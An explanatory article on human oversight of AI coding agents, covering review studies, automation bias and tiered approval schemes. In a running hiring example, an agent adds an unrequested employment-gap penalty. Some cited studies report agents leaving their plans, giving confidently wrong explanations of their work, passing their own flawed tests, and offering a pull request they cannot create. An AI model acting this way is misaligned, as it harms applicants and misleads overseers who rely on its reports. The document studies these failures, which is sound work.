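# Human oversight of AI-based decisions in software development: fairness checks and the choice between assisting and replacing human judgement

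## What does human oversight mean when AI writes and ships software?

Human oversight of an AI system is a person's power to understand, check, correct or stop what the system does, before, during or after it acts. In software development, the question of oversight concerns coding agents, which are language models that can read and change files, run commands and tests, and repeat these steps until a task is done. Earlier AI tools for programmers completed the line or function a person was typing, so the person saw each suggestion before accepting it. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language and returns a finished change, sometimes hours later, and the person who asked for it sees the steps in between only if they look.

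AI agents now produce a large share of new code. On the code-hosting site GitHub, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), citing GitHub's own figures. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that waits for checks and approval before it joins the main code. Agents drafted 110 million of them that month. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports. At Anthropic, the company's Claude models wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, and the average daily volume of code per engineer was over 45 times higher in the third quarter than in 2024, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in Europa Press'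 *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

None of these figures is an industry average. GitHub's figure records how a pull request began, regardless of who finished it, and Google and Anthropic build the models they use. The volume of code is also a poor guide to its value. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay on automating its own research, Anthropic warned that an earlier, eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Volume still matters for oversight, because someone has to check the code or decide not to.

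### Decisions about code and decisions about people

Suppose recruiters want a function that reads job applications and returns a shortlist, and the developer they ask hands the job to a coding agent. Someone or something must decide whether the code is good enough to merge and then to release. After these decisions about code come decisions about people, because the live function determines which applicants a recruiter ever sees. Decisions about people also include those made by software that grants loans or school places, and those employers make about developers with AI's help, as when a manager uses a model to screen engineers' applications or rate their work.

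A single decision about code can determine thousands of decisions about people. Mistakes are also much easier to notice in code than in decisions about people. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test, and a team can usually restore the previous version. An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant never finds out how that person would have done the job, and the applicant may never learn the reason.

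A decision about people is biased if it systematically disadvantages a group in a way that the decision's purpose does not justify. The concern is usually with groups that share a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex or race that should not affect the decision. A biased program can still run fast, never crash and meet its specification exactly.

### One change, from request to release

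Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes the traditional path of a software change as two loops. In the inner loop, a programmer writes functions, runs tests on their own machine and fixes errors. The outer loop covers everything after the programmer submits the work: code review, automated pipelines, a staging environment (a test copy of the live system) and deployment. Agents can now act in both loops, so this section follows the shortlisting function through them.

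The change starts as a specification, a statement of what the function should do. The recruiters might write only "shortlist the strongest applicants for an accounts job." That leaves nearly everything open, and an agent will fill the gaps itself unless somebody does so first. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and found that a good deal of oversight happens at this stage. Some developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also draft a plan with the agent before it writes any code, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, similarly wants people to decide up front what the product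 is for and how good it has to be, and to read the finished code selectively.

The agent then writes the code. In engineering work at Anthropic, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and the method is what can make the shortlist unfair. Suppose the agent awards two points for each year of experience, subtracts three for any employment gap longer than six months, which nobody asked it to do, and shortlists everyone with ten points or more. Two applicants each have six years' experience, but one also spent a year at home with a baby. They score 12 and 9, and only the first reaches a recruiter. Although the rule never mentions sex, it will tend to reject more women wherever women take more of the parental leave, because the gap is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. A person could catch the rule at this stage by reading the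 agent's log as it works, and stop the agent, but the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents in real time.

When the code is ready, the agent can open a pull request and write its description. A person may compare that description with the changed lines. In this case, the description might be "scores applicants on experience and continuity", which is accurate, but a hurried reader would learn very little from it.

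Automated tests run next. Each test gives the new code a prepared input and compares the result with an expected one. The agent may have written the tests too. If one test expects the applicant without a gap to score 12 and another expects the applicant with a gap to score 9, both pass, confirming that the function does what the agent intended. Whoever decides which tests should exist has to judge whether that intention was acceptable, and a person can still make that decision even when an agent writes all the tests.

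In code review, someone or something other than the author examines a pull request. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. Such arrangements appear to be common. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to a survey sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. A human reviewer can ask for changes or refuse the merge. In the shortlisting case, the penalty for gaps is not a defect in the ordinary sense, so the reviewer would need to look beyond defects and ask which applicants tend to have gaps.

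After the merge, an automated pipeline can move the change to staging and then to the live system as soon as every check passes, or it can hold the change until a named person approves the release. The team can also release the change to a small share of users first, in this case perhaps for a single vacancy, and look at the results before releasing it more widely.

Monitoring begins after release. Software can detect crashes and slow responses, restore an earlier version when something breaks, and pass the problem to an agent that writes a fix, which starts the whole sequence again. This monitoring would not flag the shortlisting function, because it runs without technical errors. To find the fault, somebody has to count how many applicants from each group are shortlisted and how many are rejected, which requires data about applicants that the function itself may not hold.

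### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

A human is in the loop when an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full automation, the output takes effect without anyone approving it or watching, although people set the system up and may look at its record later. These degrees of oversight apply to individual decisions, so the same function can have one degree for its code and another for how it sorts applicants.

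| Degree | Merging the shortlisting function | Rejecting an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A developer approves the pull request before it merges | A recruiter approves each rejection before it goes out |
| Human on the loop | An agent merges the change while a developer watches and can reverse it | The function sends rejections while a recruiter watches and can halt them |
| Full automation | An agent merges the change and nobody watches | The function sends rejections and nobody watches |

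An employer could require a developer to approve every merge and still let the function reject applicants without human review. Or it could let agents merge freely but have a recruiter read every application the function has marked down. A company's assurance that it keeps "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless the company specifies which decision that human oversees.

Writers on software also use "on the loop" more loosely. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, argues that people should build and manage the process in which agents work, rather than leave agents to themselves or inspect every line. A developer then improves the instructions, tests and checks, and may never look at a particular change. Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* gives the practical reason that code now arrives faster than people can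 review it line by line, while a human remains accountable for the result. The approach suits faults that recur, since one better check can stop all of them. It helps less with the gap penalty, a one-off choice that passes every check until somebody thinks to add one for it.

Even Anthropic, a heavy user of AI-written code, acknowledges limits to full automation. Europa Press reports that the company, in the same filing that gave Claude's share of its code, said it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive frontier models entirely autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

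### When a check is real

A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every list counts as a human in the loop but may be checking nothing. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that rules requiring oversight, including the European Union's AI Act, tend to be written on the assumption that it is feasible, without explaining what it looks like in practice. At a minimum, the reviewer needs the knowledge to judge the output, the time to do it, the authority to refuse, and a way to intervene while it can still make a difference.

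Knowledge is hard to supply because different people often hold the relevant parts. The developer can read the scoring rule but may not know that employment gaps are linked to parental leave. The recruiter probably knows this but cannot read the code. If the developer reviews the pull request alone and the recruiter sees only names and scores, both can do their checks competently and still be unable to find the fault. Drawing on earlier research, Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly argue that putting a person in the loop is not enough without "epistemic access", meaning enough insight into the system to understand it.

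In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own workforce, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and they describe human attention as the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights another figure from the study. At 250 words a minute, a person in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in one week, or about 6.4 million words, and a week has only 168 hours. This is an upper bound on the burden of review, since reviewers can check a change without reading every word an agent produced while making it. But they then have to choose what to read, and agents give poor guidance on that; one engineer in the study compared them to children who report an unopened juice box as urgently as a bleeding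 finger.

A reviewer can have the formal authority to refuse a change but find it hard to use in practice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for a person's input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic, and that one employee spoke of "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible. Under that pressure, a reviewer may feel personally responsible for the delay each refusal causes. A recruiter can face similar pressure when a manager asks why a vacancy is still open.

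Intervention has to work technically and come in time. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent mid-task did not bring it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting a coding task might take an afternoon. But a recruiter who discovers the gap penalty after the job has been filled can correct the function only for the next vacancy and can do very little for the applicants it has already rejected.

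Even a checker with all of this may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. It differs from bias against a group because it describes the person checking, while the gap penalty is a fault in what they are checking. The two can compound each other. A recruiter who sees a 9 beside a name, under a line marked 10, has a reason to move on before opening the application, which hurts the applicants the rule had already marked down.

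Augmentation means using AI to assist a person who still makes the decision. A recruiter who opens the 9-point application, sees what the gap was and overrules the score is using the function this way. If the recruiter forwards the list unread, the function's scores in effect determine the outcome, even though a person's approval is on file.

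## How do developers check the work of AI agents, and what do they miss?

In interviews in July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues asked 17 developers what they did before, during and after an agent's work. They identified four forms of oversight in the answers: limits set beforehand, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. The developers talked most about review.

Developers set limits in an agent's settings or in a file of standing instructions kept alongside the code. One developer constantly revises that file and considers it the most important asset in the setup. Others just use the default settings. Several doubted that they had much control either way, because agents sometimes do something other than what their instructions say.

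In joint planning, some developers write the few crucial lines themselves and let the agent build around them. It is hard to know how much detail to give the agent. With too little, it may write code that is too specific. One developer gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write code for exactly that trip, whereas an experienced programmer would see that the length of the break should be adjustable. But very detailed instructions take so long to write that the agent no longer saves any work.

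Most of the developers never looked at an agent's reasoning while it ran. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check at the end. Those who did step in reacted to crude signs, such as an unusually long run. Reading the agent's reasoning might not have helped them, since one developer estimated that an agent's explanation of its actions is wrong a tenth of the time and sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

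Agents now work for hours at a stretch, so developers have more to monitor than in 2025, but few seem to want to watch continuously. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable autonomy for coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. Developers who work this way depend heavily on the agent to raise problems itself. In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), agents stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns and rarely signalled uncertainty, and users typically found errors only by inspecting the output.

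The developers review finished code more or less closely depending on its purpose. One who works on a large shared system reads and approves every line, because colleagues make decisions that rely on someone knowing exactly how the code works. Another, who builds demonstrations, is happy to let the agent "run wild". Reading the code is slow because the developers didn't write it, and one spent a good deal of time working out how to change a font size. An agent asked to fix one fault may also alter other parts of the program, so the developer has to review everything again.

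### Four shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that the developers adopted to keep up, and regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. With each shortcut, the developer either checks something quicker to read than the code or does not check at all.

Many developers read the agent's plan and assume that the code follows it, but the same interviews suggest that agents depart from their plans fairly often. One developer described agents that make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. A plan can also be accurate but too general to be useful, like the description of the shortlisting function that left out the penalty for employment gaps.

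Passed tests are another substitute, but the agent that misunderstood the task may also have written the tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software in successive stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the benchmark's tests. After a stage that had gone wrong, the figure fell to 24.5%. In 94.9% of cases, the agents did not notice their earlier error and kept building on it. One of the interviewed developers suggested that people take full responsibility for the tests and then treat the code as a black box, but acknowledged that this could work only if the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted.

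For an even quicker check, developers skim the function names, the agent's summary of its changes or its diagram of the program. Skimming can reveal a missing or unnecessary component, but it is much less likely to reveal a wrong condition inside a function with a sensible name. One developer checks that the work matches the reasoning the agent gave for it, but the two can match even when the agent has misread the request.

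Developers tend to trust the agent when they work with unfamiliar technology, where they are least able to spot its mistakes. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and explained, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias in this behaviour. Another developer gives the same prompt to two different agents and has more confidence when their answers match. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right if the agents make different kinds of mistake, but models trained on much the same code may well misinterpret a request in the same way.

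These accounts come from heavy users at well-funded companies, most of them at one company. They explain how reviewers could miss faults, but measuring how many faults get through requires an experiment with known faults.

### Finding planted faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 36 people with at least basic Python skills. Each participant used a coding agent to write six small functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent fault, meaning that the code passed every check but broke a stated requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the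 checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a recorded result, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average is a poor guide to any particular piece of software. More worryingly, for 34 of the 43 silent faults they missed (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met all its requirements at four or five out of five, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether they were sure.

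Time was a better guide to whether participants dealt with the silent fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the fault once they had found it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others. When participants succeeded, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think. Software that measured diligence by keyboard activity would therefore rate the less successful reviews as more diligent.

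More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. The difference in programming skill is relevant when developers trust an agent in an unfamiliar language, because an expert in one language may be closer to a beginner in another.

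Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. Their confidence hardly changed. A visible failure also seems to have made participants more attentive, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed those 11 tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it would be a problem for anyone reviewing agents that are usually right.

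Most participants were young, intermediate programmers working on single functions, with no consequences for mistakes. The experiment also had no comparison group checking a human colleague's code, so it does not show whether people miss more in an agent's work than in a colleague's.

### Does it help to know that AI wrote the code?

Labelling AI-written code might make reviewers more careful if they are too trusting. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Human developers had written all the code before AI coding assistants were in general use. The researchers labelled some blocks as the output of an invented AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. They rotated the labels so that the same block was labelled for some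 participants but not for others.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for simple blocks but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line block. How far their eyes jumped between stopping points, a distance that is shorter when someone reads closely, did not change. Many had said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data showed only that they read it for longer. Khojah and colleagues had put faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not count how many the participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

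A label can also change what people look for. Twelve of the 32 participants applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors from it and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Some participants treated the prompt as a statement of requirements and repeatedly compared the code with it. That habit looks promising because it could expose a penalty for employment gaps that nobody had asked for.

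Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether people judge a fix differently when told that an AI wrote it. They analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals, who each saw four real security flaws with two fixes for each. AI models had written all the fixes, and all of them worked. After participants had chosen a fix, the researchers told them, falsely, that a human had written one of the two and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Most ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted a prejudice against AI. Because both fixes worked, switching reflects people's attitudes to AI and doesn't measure their ability to find faults.

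The reasons participants gave for their first choice may matter more for oversight. Besides correctness, they favoured fixes that came with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw. Language models are very good at writing clear explanations, even of code that is wrong. Pete Hodgson, head of technology at Tribe AI, similarly complains in LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) that bugs are harder to find because everything around them looks so thorough and professional.

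### When an AI reviewer comments first

Many teams now have an AI tool comment on a pull request before a person opens it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) report the main controlled experiment on how this affects the human reviewer. They asked 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, to review small programs containing planted problems such as logic errors, duplicated code and documentation that did not match the program. The developers did a third of the 72 reviews unaided and started another third from a review by GPT-4, then a leading model. For the rest, they started from a review listing every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as the work of an AI.

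Developers who reviewed code without AI found a median of 50% of the planted problems, which shows that professionals miss a great deal even in ordinary code review. This makes the result a useful comparison for the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, although the tasks were different.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review also ended up with a median of 50% of the problems. But GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average, so the developers added very little. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised and tended to stay near the lines it had commented on. Together, the unaided developers commented on 484 different lines of code, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371. The AI-assisted reviews contained more issues in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor. In one program, code that should have converted numbers to base 16 used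 base 8. GPT-4 missed this error, and a reviewer who moves from one AI comment to the next has no particular reason to examine that code.

The AI reviews didn't save time either. Even developers who had the complete list of problems took about as long as those working alone, since they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. But they reported nearly all the planted problems, so a good enough AI reviewer could improve the result a great deal, and current models are far better than GPT-4. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the human reviewer has submitted their own, which would protect the reviewer's independence but rule out saving time.

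Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model, and the evidence on this point is thin. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers from October, still relies on a controlled study with these same findings when it warns against trusting AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed reviewers about AI-written pull requests, calls for controlled studies of their automation bias and fatigue. Better models could make the steering effect harmless by leaving fewer faults to find, or they could make it worse if reviewers stopped looking anywhere else and the few remaining faults were serious.

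### Human and AI reviewers in open-source projects

Records from real projects show how people respond to AI's code and comments, though they can't show how many faults reviewers missed. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 active open-source projects on GitHub, covering 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation was a thread of comments on one block of changed code. The researchers used account names to classify code authors and reviewers as human or AI, and used a language model to label what each opening comment was about. The model's labels agreed closely with one researcher's on a sample of 383.

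Conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed code by other people. The absolute difference is small, from an average of 1.76 comments to about 1.97, and longer threads did not always mean closer scrutiny. In one 16-turn thread, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The reviewer later had to ask where it was, and the agent replied that it could not create pull requests. Only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3%, involved people reviewing AI-written code, so this finding rests on much less data than the total number of conversations suggests.

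The comments themselves differed more. Over 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers did both too, but 31% of their comments on code written by other people were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. The share was 17% for AI-written code. Reviewers are probably most likely to uncover a rule like the gap penalty by asking such questions.

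Developers adopted 56.5% of the specific code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. An earlier study of AI review tools on GitHub, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), similarly found that 60% of valid human comments led to changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. The 16.6% rate understates how much AI reviewers contributed. They made 88,011 suggestions to the humans' 25,673, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each. But someone also had to deal with or ignore the more than 73,000 AI suggestions that developers didn't adopt.

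Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of the AI suggestions that developers had rejected. Of these, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the program. In another 24%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the suggestion had presumably identified a real problem. Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality for human suggestions too, since a code author may accept a senior colleague's suggestion out of deference.

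The AI reviewers' suggestions that developers adopted slightly increased the code's cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths a program can take, while those from human reviewers slightly reduced it. The average changes per suggestion were +0.044 and −0.063. AI suggestions also added more code, an average of 0.24 lines against 0.09 for human suggestions. These differences would not matter for a single change, but accepting thousands of AI suggestions could make a project's code somewhat harder to review. However, the projects were not randomly assigned to human or AI reviewers, and some of the comments from human accounts may have been written with AI.

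AI reviewers rarely examined AI-written code in this dataset. In 94% of the 928 conversations where they did, the agent was reviewing its own code.

### More code for the same reviewers

The pressure on reviewers is clearest in surveys, but the best-known figures come from one sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so gains if customers believe that human reviewers are overwhelmed. Kerner reports on this survey, published in November 2026 by LeadDev, which runs conferences and a website for engineering leaders. It had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it.

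Half of the respondents said that each developer had been opening at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown in size. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45%. Reviews had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%. In a separate LeadDev survey published earlier in the year, 29% of respondents found that reviews took longer with AI, 24% found them quicker and 47% noticed no change.

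In the November survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. But 58% said they understood the code's intent though not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge what a change might affect elsewhere in the system. These figures are self-reported, and the experiments above give little reason to trust reviewers' opinions of their own thoroughness, which they probably overstate if anything.

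CodeRabbit also produced a widely quoted comparison of code quality. According to LeadDev, it examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in each AI-generated one and 6.45 in each human one, a ratio of about 1.7. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest here too. The count per pull request also depends on how much code each one contains, so part of the gap could reflect longer changes. *SWE-chat* provides some independent support for the general direction, at least for security. It found that code users had left largely to the agent introduced vulnerabilities, as detected by an automated scanner, at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone.

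When agents produce more pull requests and a team does not hire more reviewers, either a backlog builds up or each review gets shorter. Suppose a team receives 40 pull requests a week and spends 30 minutes on each, which takes 20 reviewer hours. Agents then raise the number to 50, an increase of 25%. If reviewers still spend 30 minutes on each, 10 pull requests are waiting at the end of the first week and 40 at the end of the fourth, which is a full week's work. If they review all 50 in the same 20 hours, each gets 24 minutes. Reviewing all 50 for 30 minutes each would take 25 hours. This assumes that pull requests stay the same size and are no harder to read, which is optimistic given what the respondents said.

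Nobody sees the missing six minutes, whereas a backlog is obvious to everyone, including the managers who want the features in it. A team might eventually notice that more faults are reaching users as a result, but only if it counts them. Just 22% of respondents said their organisations did, and about 24% said theirs tracked no measure of code review at all.

### Control without reading the code

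A team that cannot read all its code can try to control the work in other ways. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe an extreme case, a platform that handles notes, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice. An operator with no formal training in software engineering directed the coding agents that wrote it, and she could never realistically have reviewed the code thoroughly. The study draws on two interviews with her, in June and August 2026, and on six months of project records.

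The operator left the coding and most of the technical review to AI agents but kept the decisions that would have lasting consequences. She described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach before it began. The finished code went through automated tests and then to a second agent, which had not seen the conversation that produced the code. She then tried it out herself on a private staging copy of the platform. Nothing reached the live system without her explicit approval, and the coding agents never had access to live data. The agents could propose lessons for future sessions, but they kept only those she had approved.

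This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she had intended, but much less well for things she knew about only through software reports. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running and produced no error. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 20 of 100 checks never started and the other 80 passed, it would show 100%. In the most damaging incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

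She learned to check the tests themselves. After a failure, she had the agents recreate the fault on purpose and confirm that the relevant test now failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. This directly counters the habit of treating passed tests as proof, and a developer who can read code could use it just as well. But it takes extra work for every test and can only guard against faults that somebody has already thought of.

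Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks that had built up in this way with four outside lists of security risks and requirements, and found that they covered 69 of 84 items. They note that this does not make the platform secure. The operator had helped to design the process she was describing. There was also no second project for comparison, so the study cannot show whether her method let through more faults than ordinary code review would have. The reviewing agents belonged to the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same faults. The operator's most reliable check, trying the software in staging, would probably have passed the shortlisting function, because it returns a plausible list of applicants every time.

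## Which changes need a person's approval before release?

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks reviewers who already miss a good deal get worse if they have to approve every change and every action an agent takes. He told *The Register* that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one (Hembree, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, 2026). He compares them to hospital staff who jump at every alarm on their first day and stop responding after enough false ones. This is an analogy, not a measurement, and Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running AI agents, which customers can use far more freely if nobody has to approve each step. But Brandwine's view fits the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants seemed to become less alert after a task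 with correct code.

Releasing changes without review also causes problems. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, warns that a team which rushes changes through review may meet the same bottleneck later, in testing or deployment, and then spend longer debugging code that nobody on the team understands. When something goes wrong, nobody can explain why the change seemed safe to release, which is a problem for any company and a more serious one for a bank whose regulator asks for an explanation.

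Under graduated oversight, the amount of human scrutiny depends on what a change could do. Some changes go live after automated checks alone, and others need a person's approval first.

### Sorting changes by what could go wrong

A team can sort changes by how much harm a fault could do, how easily the team could undo that harm, how soon anyone would notice, and whether the change affects people's rights, such as the right to equal treatment. The examples below show how the answers can differ.

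| Change | Possible harm | Can the team undo it? | When would a fault show? | Are people's rights at stake? | Suitable approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on a help page | A reader is briefly confused | Yes, in minutes | Almost at once | No | Automated checks only |
| Change how a shop calculates card payments | Thousands of customers pay the wrong amount | Only by refunding them | Within hours or days | Sometimes | A person approves the release |
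| Delete customer records after seven years | The company loses records it still needs | Only with a working backup | Perhaps months later | Sometimes | A person approves the plan and the release |
| Penalise employment gaps in the shortlisting function | Good applicants lose the chance of a job | Only for future vacancies | Perhaps never | Yes | Someone who understands hiring approves the rule, and a developer approves the code |

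The length of a change is a poor guide to its risk, since the gap penalty might take up a single line. Being able to restore the previous version quickly can also be misleading, because a team will do so only once somebody has noticed a problem. A fault that stays hidden for a year is hard to reverse, even if restoring the previous version works perfectly.

A developer in a hurry has a reason to mark their own change as low-risk, and may not know that the payment system relies on the small date function they edited. Basing the risk category on which systems a change can affect is safer, and software can trace many of those connections automatically.

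### A framework for regulated industries

The most detailed scheme of this kind for coding agents is in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, June 2026), which sorts coding tasks into three tiers, using banking as the main example. The tier depends on how close the code is to customers, whether the bank can reverse the change without harming them, whether the task involves personal data, and whether the code affects a "strategic" function, meaning one for which a regulator requires human oversight.

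Tier 1 covers strategic functions. If the task is to lower the loan approval threshold, the agent stops before it writes any code, and a person reviews the proposed approach and changes it if necessary. That person or another then examines the evidence before the code goes live. Tier 2 covers changes that customers meet directly, such as a new date filter in a banking app. It also covers code that supports customer systems indirectly, if the code involves personal data or the bank couldn't reverse the change. The agent writes and tests Tier 2 changes alone, and a person approves the release. Kang calls this "human-over-the-loop", although it puts a human in the loop for the release. Everything else falls into Tier 3, which is mostly internal tools. These changes go live once they pass automated checks, and people get involved only if monitoring detects something unusual.

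In every tier, the system keeps a log of the classification, a trace of how the agent produced the code, and the results of tests and security scans. In Tiers 1 and 2, it also keeps the reviewer's identity and a signed authorisation. In Tier 1, it also records the reasons for the approval and what the reviewer changed.

Kang argues that raising any of the risks can never move a task to a lighter tier, and sketches a proof. But the published procedure doesn't have this property, because it assigns every customer-facing change to Tier 2 before it checks for links to strategic functions. An internal change with a direct link to loan approval goes to Tier 1, but if customers also used it, it would go to Tier 2, which gets less scrutiny. Uncertain classifications have the same problem, because an unclear internal task goes to Tier 1 and an equally unclear customer-facing one goes to Tier 2. A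 bank adopting the procedure could fix both faults by running the checks in a different order.

The shortlisting function could also escape review. Recruiters use it inside the company, so a bank could reasonably classify it as internal. An internal task that uses personal data still goes to Tier 3 unless the bank has listed hiring as a strategic function. The penalty for employment gaps would then go live without human approval. Tier 3 relies on monitoring to make up for the lack of approval, but monitoring would detect nothing unusual here. The framework's criteria don't include how soon a fault would show.

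Kang acknowledges that the framework has not been tested in real use. Kang estimates that graduated oversight would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of ungoverned coding agents, with a central figure of 91%, but this is a weighted average of assumptions. For the central figure, Kang assumes that 70% of tasks fall into Tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed, 20% fall into Tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% fall into Tier 1 and keep 55%. A team with more high-risk work would get a lower figure. The estimate covers only speed, not how many faults the approvals would stop. Kang matches the framework's parts to the requirements of the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk, but no regulator has confirmed the match.

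A type of task can move to a lighter tier of oversight after at least 20 consecutive deployments without anomalies, if reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of changes and the compliance department agrees. This rule deserves caution because a low rejection rate may mean either that the agent's work is good or that the approvers have stopped reading it. Kang proposes tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something, which should help distinguish the two.

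### When a review pays for itself

Where a fault would cost money, a team can estimate whether a review is worth its price. Review pays when:

(chance of a harmful fault) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (loss if it gets through) > cost of the review

The chance of a fault here means the chance of a fault that automated tests have missed, since the reviewer adds nothing by finding one that a test would have stopped. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour, so it costs $25, and the reviewer catches 30% of harmful faults. The 30% is an assumption, and the real rate varies a great deal with the task and the reviewer.

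A correction to the text of a web page might have a 0.1% chance of a harmful fault that would cost $500. Reviewing it costs $25 and saves 0.001 × 0.30 × $500, or $0.15 on average. A change to the payment system might have a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $200,000. Reviewing that change saves 0.02 × 0.30 × $200,000, or $1,200 on average, which is 48 times the cost of the review.

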